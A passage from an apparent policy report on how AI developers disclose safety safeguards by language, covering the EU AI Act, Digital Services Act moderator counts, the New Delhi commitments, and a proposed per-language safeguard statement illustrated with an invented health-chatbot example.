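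Annex XII of the EU AI Act lists the minimum documentation a developer must give to companies that use its model, and Annex XI covers the technical documentation that regulators can request. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily, includes a form for recording this information. A deployer that receives a completed form should ask which languages each safety result is based on. Outside researchers may never see the answer, because the developer doesn't owe them the documentation.

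Article 53 also exempts developers from supplying this documentation if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights and basic technical information public, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. So a small open model can fall outside both this duty and California's.

The Act has another set of rules for high-risk systems, such as software that decides which emergency patients a hospital should treat first. Under Article 13, the provider of such a system has to supply instructions that describe the system's capabilities and limitations, including, where appropriate, how well it performs for the specific groups it is meant for. Speakers of a minority language could well be one such group. Once these rules apply, the provider of an emergency triage system for a Latvian hospital would have a strong reason to report results in Latvian, and probably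 in Russian as well. The provider would need results for its own system, even if the developer of the underlying model had published results for the model.

### Counting moderators by language

The closest legal precedent for requiring companies to report on a safeguard by language concerns social media. Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under the rule, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a platform must publish at least every six months how many people it assigns to content moderation, "broken down by each applicable official language of the Member States". It must also describe their qualifications and linguistic expertise, and the training and support it gives them.

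The same list also requires very large platforms to report Article 15's indicators of accuracy for automated moderation, with separate figures for each official language. This part of the law is the most relevant to AI models because a platform's automated filter does much the same job as a guard model.

DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) describes the staffing duty as also covering very large search engines. But the paragraph that requires the breakdown, as the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces it, mentions only online platforms. The difference could matter for a chatbot built into a search engine.

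The early reports contained some striking figures. DutchNews' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023) found these numbers in X's report for a global team of 2,294 moderators:

| Language | Moderators | Share of the team |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2,294 | 100% |
| German | 81 | 3.5% |
| French | 52 | 2.3% |
| Portuguese | 41 | 1.8% |
| Dutch | 1 | 0.04% |

These figures are from 2023, and X's staffing may have changed since. They still show that a simple breakdown by language can reveal a gap that a total would hide. If X had advertised only that it had more than two thousand moderators and supported Dutch, a Dutch user would have had no reason to suspect that only one of them could read her complaint properly.

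The table doesn't show how well X moderated Dutch, because one moderator might be enough for a language with very few posts. For example, a platform with 80 German moderators for 40 million German posts and one Dutch moderator for 500,000 Dutch posts would have two moderators per million posts in both languages. X's 41 Portuguese speakers might also have spent much of their time on posts from Brazil.

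*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* combined the official moderator counts for six platforms with separate estimates of how much people posted in each language, and still found large disparities. Smaller platforms had no moderators for the national languages of millions of EU users, and Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators per unit of content than English. Núñez-Cansado and Quintana Gómez, in *Human Resource Management in Social Media Content Moderation*, also found substantial disparities between languages. The EU's rule produced useful evidence, but researchers had to supply the volume of posts themselves to compare languages fairly.

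A platform could hire fifty Dutch-speaking moderators who make poor decisions, so the number of moderators measures effort rather than quality. The accuracy indicators should be more informative, but a lot depends on how a platform calculates them. Suppose 1,000 Dutch posts break the rules, and the filter removes 50 of them along with one harmless post. The platform could report an accuracy of 98% because about 98% of the removals were correct, even though the filter missed 95% of the posts it should have removed. As with guard models, a reader needs the filter's recall as well as its precision.

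Covering only official EU languages also leaves out widely used languages with no official status. A policy brief from the College of Europe describes this gap and discusses its consequences for relations between Europe and Arab countries. The brief notes that the Act's separate duty to assess systemic risks does require platforms to consider linguistic differences. But a platform can consider Arabic in a risk assessment without publishing how accurate its filter is in Arabic. If lawmakers copied the list of official EU languages into a rule for AI models, the rule would cover Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but not Hausa, which has tens of millions.

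### The New Delhi commitments

The European Commission can fine very large platforms that break the Digital Services Act, and California's Attorney General can sue developers for civil penalties under SB 53. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments rely on companies to comply voluntarily. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced them on 19 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit.

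The Asia Group's *India’s AI Trajectory* (2026), an account by a consultancy, names eleven participants. Seven are Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, and the other four are the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The list in Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* is the same without Amazon and Cohere. Neither list claims to be complete, so a missing name doesn't prove that a company refused to sign. (The New Delhi Declaration, which 89 countries and international organisations supported at the same summit, is a separate document.)

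The companies promised to publish, by the next summit, anonymised and aggregated findings about how people use AI across the economy. They also promised to improve how they assess AI systems across languages, cultures and local contexts. In The Asia Group's summary, only the first promise requires publication or sets a deadline. If the official wording is similar, a company could test its model's refusals in Hausa, find that they fail, and keep its promise without disclosing the result.

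A company could also keep the promise without testing any safeguards, because "evaluation" is a broad term. OpenAI's general knowledge exam in fourteen languages would probably count, although it doesn't test refusals.

Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), who are researchers and advocates from civil society groups and universities, are more enthusiastic. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, they call the pledge a "massive step forward" because it recognises that current tests miss much of how people use language around the world. They accept that the pledge is not binding and worry that it will become a box-checking exercise. To prevent this, they want companies to publish detailed results periodically and to tell the communities that helped with the tests what has improved.

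Bhatia and colleagues also want evaluators who are independent of the companies. They object that the developers that do give outside researchers access to their models can choose who gets it. They propose that companies protect good-faith researchers from legal threats, as some software companies already do for people who look for security flaws. This would help with languages that a developer has no plans to test. A university in northern Nigeria, for example, could examine a model's refusals in Hausa without waiting for the developer to invite it.

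One of their examples, Samiksha, shows what a good multilingual evaluation might look like. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, created this set of tests with experts such as India's community health workers. These workers know how people look for health information and what stops them from finding it, so they could tell the testers which terms people use and how long an answer they prefer. Tests like these would suit the clinic in Nairobi much better than a translated exam. But they mostly measure whether answers are useful, so the clinic would still need to know how the model responds to suicidal messages.

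It is too early to judge whether companies have kept the promise. The Asia Group expects them to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework. According to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the G7 countries asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring whether organisations follow a voluntary code of conduct, and the framework grew out of that request. Reporting would therefore be voluntary, like the pledge itself. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and people will expect to see some progress by then.

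In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several of the companies that signed, cited the commitments in its brief on tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks. The brief describes multilingual testing as still limited and recommends reporting results by language instead of combining them into one score. It lists standard disclosure norms among the areas for future work, so five months after the summit the Forum did not think that developers had agreed on what to disclose.

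If developers agree on a reporting standard, California's SB 53 could give it some force. The law requires large frontier developers to describe in their published safety frameworks how they approach "industry-consensus best practices". It also encourages, but does not require, developers to make their transparency reports at least as good as industry best practice. If developers agreed to report the results of biological misuse tests separately for each language, a large developer could still publish a single score, but it would have to explain publicly how it approached the shared standard. The law would not have this effect for self-harm or medical advice, because it does not require the frameworks to cover them.

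## What a per-language safeguard statement should contain

Developers have not agreed on what to disclose about safeguards in different languages, but they can build on existing work. Researchers have designed standard documents for describing datasets and models since 2018, and several groups have recently proposed ways to report safety by language.

### What existing documents ask about language

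Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement in 2018 for people who publish collections of text. The University of Washington Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide III* (2024) has separate headings for the language varieties in the data, the people who produced the text, the people who labelled it, limitations, and maintenance. A properly completed statement would have to identify the language more specifically than "Arabic" or "Chinese".

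Gebru and colleagues' datasheets document similar information for data of any kind, including how the creators collected it and what others should use it for. Their questions apply to photographs as well as text, so datasheets have no separate section on language. Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, document models. A developer is supposed to break down a model's results by the groups and conditions that matter for its use. The developer decides whether language is one of them, and Google's card for Gemma 4, for example, doesn't name any language for its safety tests.

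Even a careful document can mislead if its creators fill it in once for several languages. Onuoha and colleagues give the example of XTREMESPEECH, a collection of hateful and inflammatory posts from four countries. Its creators recruited local fact-checkers as annotators and published a full data statement. But the annotators' agreement on the Kenyan posts was only 0.13, little better than chance. Because the data statement describes good practice for the whole collection, a reader interested only in Swahili could easily assume that the Swahili labels are reliable.

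Weaknesses also tend to occur together in the same language. A dataset's creators can truthfully write that they cover hate speech in Hausa, that most of their translations passed a quality check, and that the data are available on request. If the Hausa translations failed that check, and the Hausa data cover the fewest harms and are the hardest to get, readers can't tell from these separate claims. They could if everything about Hausa were in one row.

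*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scorecard for developers' transparency, doesn't require per-language reporting on safeguards. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Only one indicator has "language" in its name, and it concerns the mix of languages in the training text. Other indicators cover safeguards, including whether a developer tests how well they work and gives outsiders enough detail to repeat the test. Their short definitions don't mention language, so a developer that tested its refusals only in English could apparently still earn the points.

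Adding an indicator to the Foundation Model Transparency Index might be an easy way to change developers' habits. In the 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each after the index team asked them for reports. The effect may not last, since the average score fell from 58 to about 41 in 2025. Part of that drop may be due to stricter criteria, because the team raised the standard for several indicators, according to the project's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

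### Current proposals and where they differ

The most detailed recent proposal is the Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief. It covers biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, but most of its advice on reporting would suit other harms too. The Forum wants developers to report results by language, by dialect or script where relevant, by type of harm and by how the testers tried to get harmful answers. It also wants them to report how often the graders disagreed, to check an LLM judge in each language before relying on it, and to test the model and the finished product separately.

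The Forum accepts that nobody can test 7,000 languages thoroughly. It suggests three tiers: full testing capability for a set of high-priority languages, basic capability for others, and a minimum safety floor for lower-resource languages. Developers would choose the priority languages using criteria such as the number of speakers, the variety of scripts and where dangerous groups operate.

Onuoha and colleagues want anyone who publishes a multilingual dataset to include a table with the size, origin and format of the data in each language, and they want conferences to consider requiring one for submission. A developer that cites such a dataset as its test data should describe the part in the language it is making a claim about. If the dataset's creators didn't measure agreement between annotators, they should say why. Sometimes there is a good reason, such as sparing people from reading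 more abuse than necessary.

Yong and colleagues recommend that developers publish a disclaimer for any language in which they have done no safety training. They also repeat the Bender Rule, that researchers should always name the languages they studied, even if English is the only one. Peppin and colleagues argued in their 2024 primer that reporting language coverage would reveal possible safety gaps, but they didn't specify which safeguards or test details to report. In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, a 2025 paper for researchers, policymakers and governance experts, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues describe the obstacles to closing the language gap.

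These proposals agree that one overall score is not enough, but they disagree on some practical points. Yong and colleagues base their disclaimer on safety training, while the Forum bases its reporting on testing. Safety training in a language is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliable refusals in that language, so a deployer needs the test result more than the training history. When there is no test result, the training history still gives the deployer some idea of how worried to be.

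The Forum's tiers would concentrate effort on priority languages, whereas Yong and colleagues warn that developers mostly test the languages they fine-tuned on and that safeguards may be weakest in the languages they skip. The Forum partly agrees, because it wants tests of deliberate attacks to cover a broader range of languages than other tests do. The two positions are compatible if developers use tiers to decide how thoroughly to test a language, but not whether to mention it in the statement. A tier is only a plan for testing, so putting Hausa in the third tier would not show whether the model met the minimum floor in Hausa.

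The hardest disagreement is over whether safety standards should differ by language. Yong and colleagues suggest that researchers explore safety thresholds suited to each language's culture and users. Different standards make sense for deciding what counts as harmful, since a word can be an insult in one country and a compliment in another. They are much riskier for deciding how many harmful answers to tolerate. A developer could set a limit of 2% harmful answers in English and 15% in Hausa, then announce that it met its standard in both. Developers that use different limits should publish them beside the results.

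### A synthesis of the proposals

The table below is a synthesis. No organisation has adopted it as a standard. Each row of a developer's statement would cover one safeguard in one language, and the row would have these columns:

| Column | What the developer enters |
|---|---|
| Language and safeguard | The language, its variety and script, and one named safeguard |
| Status | Not applied, not tested, tested and weaker, or tested and comparable |
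| Operation | Whether the safeguard runs on this language, and in which products |
| Training | How much safety training used this language, and whether people wrote the examples in it or translated them |
| Test | The number of prompts, and whether they were translated, adapted or written in the language |
| Graders | How many fluent speakers graded answers, how often they agreed, and how many unsafe answers any LLM judge missed |
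| Harms | The number of prompts for each harm, and the important harms left out |
| Conversation | Single messages, longer conversations or both |
| Result | The unsafe response rate and its interval, the English rate on the same prompts, the standard, and how often the model wrongly refused harmless requests |
| Version and date | The exact model or filter, and when the test took place |
| Advice | What a deployer should do or avoid in this language |

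The columns on graders and harms come mainly from the Forum's brief, and the column on test data comes mainly from Onuoha and colleagues' audit. The training column is included because Yong and colleagues asked for disclaimers. The operation and version columns address problems with existing products, such as AWS filters that don't cover every language and Copilot's election block, which changed within months.

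The graders column matters because, as Lucas and colleagues observe, safety work in languages other than English tends to use translated data, fewer graders and less red-teaming. Two languages could each have a reported failure rate of 3%, one graded by two fluent speakers and the other by an LLM judge that nobody had checked.

In the status column, "not applied" means the safeguard doesn't run in the language, and "not tested" means it runs but nobody has measured how well it works there. "Tested and weaker" means it did worse than in English by more than chance is likely to explain. The developer can write "tested and comparable" only if its test was large enough to rule out a gap bigger than a margin set beforehand.

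A safeguard that is comparable across two languages still has to meet the stated standard, because it can perform equally badly in both. If a model gives harmful answers to 12% of requests in both English and French, its French safeguard is comparable to its English one, but neither language counts as safeguarded under a 5% standard.

Some tests will be too small to support either of the last two labels. If the interval runs from 1 point better than English to 9 points worse, and the margin is 3 points, the developer should publish the figures and mark the result "inconclusive". A deployer should then treat the safeguard as not tested.

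### One health service, three decisions

Suppose a health-information service wants to offer a chatbot in French, Swahili and Hausa to people in Niger, Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo. It looks up the model's trained refusals in the developer's statement. The developer counts a language as safeguarded if the whole interval for unsafe answers is below 5%, and as comparable if any gap from English is smaller than 3 points. All of the details are invented, and the three rows appear here as columns so that they fit on the page:

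| | French | Swahili | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Tested and comparable | Tested and weaker | Not tested |
| Operation | Yes, in all products | Yes, in all products | Yes, in all products |
| Training | 20,000 examples, half written in French | 3,000 machine-translated examples | None |
| Test | 600 prompts, translated and corrected | The same 600 prompts, translated and corrected | None |
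| Graders | Two fluent speakers graded every answer | Two fluent speakers graded every answer | None |
| Harms | Self-harm (120 prompts), dangerous medical requests, violence, fraud | The same | None |
| Conversation | Single messages | Single messages | None |
| Unsafe answers (English 2.0%) | 2.5%, interval 1.5% to 4.1% | 9.0%, interval 7.0% to 11.6% | Unknown |
| Gap from English | 0.5 points, interval −0.7 to 1.7 | 7.0 points, interval 4.7 to 9.3 | Unknown |
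| Unsafe answers on self-harm | 3 of 120 | 18 of 120 | Unknown |
| Wrongly refused harmless requests (English 4%) | 5% | 11% | Unknown |
| Version and date | Model 2.1, June 2026 | Model 2.1, June 2026 | Model 2.1 |
| Advice | Check longer conversations | Do not rely on the model alone for crisis messages | Test before any medical use |

The service launches in French. The overall result meets the standard, and the test was large enough to rule out a gap of 3 points. But 3 of the 120 answers on self-harm were unsafe, so the true rate could be about 7%, and the developer tested only single messages. The service therefore has a nurse read a sample of the French conversations about self-harm every week.

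In Swahili, the service launches a narrower product. The chatbot answers questions about clinic leaflets, and a separate filter sends messages about self-harm to a nurse. Before choosing the filter, the service checks the filter's own Swahili row. Suppose the filter catches 80% of self-harm messages. The model answers 15% of such messages harmfully, so about 3% would still get a harmful answer even if the two layers fail independently. The service also tells its nurses to expect complaints about unhelpful answers, because the model wrongly refuses harmless requests nearly three times as often in Swahili as in English.

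The service doesn't launch the chatbot in Hausa and offers written information and a telephone line instead. It also pays Hausa-speaking health workers to write test prompts, because Onuoha and colleagues found no dataset with self-harm prompts in Hausa. If the filter didn't run on Hausa, the row would have read "not applied", and the service would have done better to spend the testing money on another filter.

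A developer could have summarised the same facts as "supports French, Swahili and Hausa, with multilingual safety testing", and the service might then have launched the same product in all three languages. Even with the full statement, the service has to check whether the medical information is correct in each language.

### Dialects and mixed languages

The service tested its safeguards in standard French, but its users write from Niamey and Kinshasa. The Swahili test has a bigger problem, because many people in Nairobi mix Swahili with English. PolitiKweli, a Kenyan dataset in Onuoha and colleagues' audit, has 6,345 tweets that mix the two languages and only 211 entirely in Swahili. Its creators set out to collect mixed tweets, so the proportion doesn't represent Kenyan writing in general, but a test written only in Swahili would still miss this mixed writing.

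*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* describes the same habit among people who combine Hindi or Arabic with English. Safety can also depend on the script. Yong and colleagues cite research in which models were safe in standard Arabic script but not in Arabizi, an informal way of writing Arabic in Latin letters. People also write Hausa in Ajami, a script derived from Arabic, but all 25 language slices in the audit use Latin script.

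A developer can name the language variety it tested in each row. Separate rows for every dialect, script and mixture would make the statement unmanageable, so the developer can add one only when it has evidence that the safeguards work differently for that variety or when many of the product's users write in it. For Swahili, the developer might write "Standard Swahili, tested; Swahili mixed with English, not tested". A clinic in Nairobi that receives mostly mixed-language messages would then know that the Standard Swahili result doesn't cover them.

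A deployer can help decide which language mixtures need rows in the statement, because it sees what its users write. It could count how many of its first thousand messages mix languages and send the developer that count without sharing the messages.

### When a model or filter changes

A result applies only to the version the developer tested. Wan and colleagues found that all 13 companies in the index published a change log for their main model, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, didn't publish a protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Without such a protocol, a deployer may struggle to tell whether it is still using the version in the statement.

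If a developer replaces a filter, the rows on the model's own refusals remain valid, but the rows on the filter and on the whole product don't, because those tests used the old filter. A developer whose statement covers 40 languages would have to change 40 filter rows and 40 product rows to "not tested on this version" until it had repeated the tests. It should keep the old results visible with their dates, since they still provide some evidence, though weak.

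Repeating every test would be expensive. The developer could first run 50 prompts in each language with an LLM judge, then have fluent speakers check the languages where the results changed a lot. A small automated test can't show that nothing has changed, so the rows for the other languages should remain "not tested on this version". Wan and colleagues quote a similar Google policy, under which the company may phase releases by language and test that its safeguards work before expanding.

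The test also becomes outdated. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to update their tests regularly and keep them from leaking into training data. Leaks are particularly hard to detect in languages other than English, where a leaked prompt may be a translation of a public English one. But if a developer replaces all the prompts, it can't compare new results with old ones. A sensible compromise would be to keep half the prompts private and fixed, and replace the other half each year.

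### Who checks the statement

A developer writes its own statement and could lose customers over a bad result, so outsiders need a way to check some of the rows. The dataset audit by Onuoha and colleagues shows what such checks can catch. They found two datasets whose descriptions implied that people had written the prompts in the target language, although the methods sections described machine translation from English. They also found that they had mistakenly listed one dataset under Hausa when it contained no Hausa.

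An auditor could check a row of a safeguard statement by having two independent speakers of the language grade a random sample of the answers behind it. Suppose the developer reported 2.5% unsafe answers in French and the new graders found eight in a sample of 100. If the reported rate were right, the chance of finding eight or more would be below 1%, giving the auditor good reason to question the developer's grading. The auditor should also run some new prompts, because regrading can't show whether the developer chose easy ones.

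Auditors wouldn't have to check every row. If 12 of a statement's 120 rows were false, checking 12 rows at random would catch at least one false row about 74% of the time, assuming the auditor recognised false rows when checking them. A developer wouldn't know which rows the auditor would pick, so it would have a reason to be honest about all of them.

It is less clear who should do this work. A commercial auditor might have no Hausa speakers, and one paid by the developer might hesitate to criticise it. The Forum suggests government AI safety and security institutes are well placed to bring together native speakers with expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and to provide secure facilities. Universities and health organisations would be better suited to checking self-harm or medical requests. Whoever does it, the row should name the checker and show whether an outsider tested the model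 or only read the developer's report.

### What to publish and what to restrict

Each row's status, harms tested, version and advice should be public. Deployers need this information before they choose a model, when they may have no contract with the developer. Failure rates for common harms such as self-harm should usually also be public, because publishing them helps people in danger far more than it helps attackers.

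The Forum proposes publishing methods and aggregate results while keeping sensitive test items private. It also wants a standard datasheet for each test, listing the threat it represents, its assumptions about the local culture and the rules for handling it. A developer could publish that datasheet, share detailed results on weapons and cyberattacks with government testers, and give the prompts only to people who need them to check the work.

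Developers should restrict as few results as they can and always publish enough for a small deployer to know that a weakness exists. For example, the public row could read "tested and weaker on fraud; details on request". There is a case for sharing some results only with deployers, such as which kinds of fraud get past a filter in a particular language, because a bank could use them to choose extra checks and publishing them might help criminals. But this restriction protects less than it seems to. An attacker can open a paid account if that is enough to count as a deployer, and the clinic in Nairobi can't see the results if the developer accepts only large customers. Anyone can also download an open-weight model without contacting its developer.

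### The cost for small developers

In the invented example, a speaker who spends two minutes on each answer needs 20 hours to grade 600 answers, so two speakers need 40 hours between them for each language. Grading 40 languages would take 1,600 hours, or about 40 working weeks for one person, not counting the time to correct translations or write new prompts. A company with ten employees can't do that for every release.

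A developer can still fill in the status column, and for some languages nobody could do much more at present. UNDP's *Building Safer AI for All Languages* warns that most lower-resource languages still can't be tested systematically for safety. It recommends working in stages, starting with whether a model recognises the script and understands the language. If a model can't hold a conversation in a language, its developer should say so instead of running a safety test on garbled answers.

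Wan and colleagues' index scores suggest that size does not stop companies from being open. IBM scored 95 out of 100, and two start-ups, Writer and AI21 Labs, came next with 72 and 66, while xAI scored 14. AI21 Labs had scored 25 in 2023. However, companies earn most of their points by describing what they already know, which costs much less than hiring speakers of forty languages.

A fair rule would require every developer to complete the status column for the languages in which it promotes its model, but require full tests only from developers with enough money or users to justify them. A small developer that retrains someone else's model could save work by linking to the original developer's statement, but it should mark the rows on refusals "not tested after retraining". It can then use its limited budget to test the language and harm that matter most to its users, for example with 300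 self-harm prompts in Swahili instead of 10 prompts in each of 30 languages.
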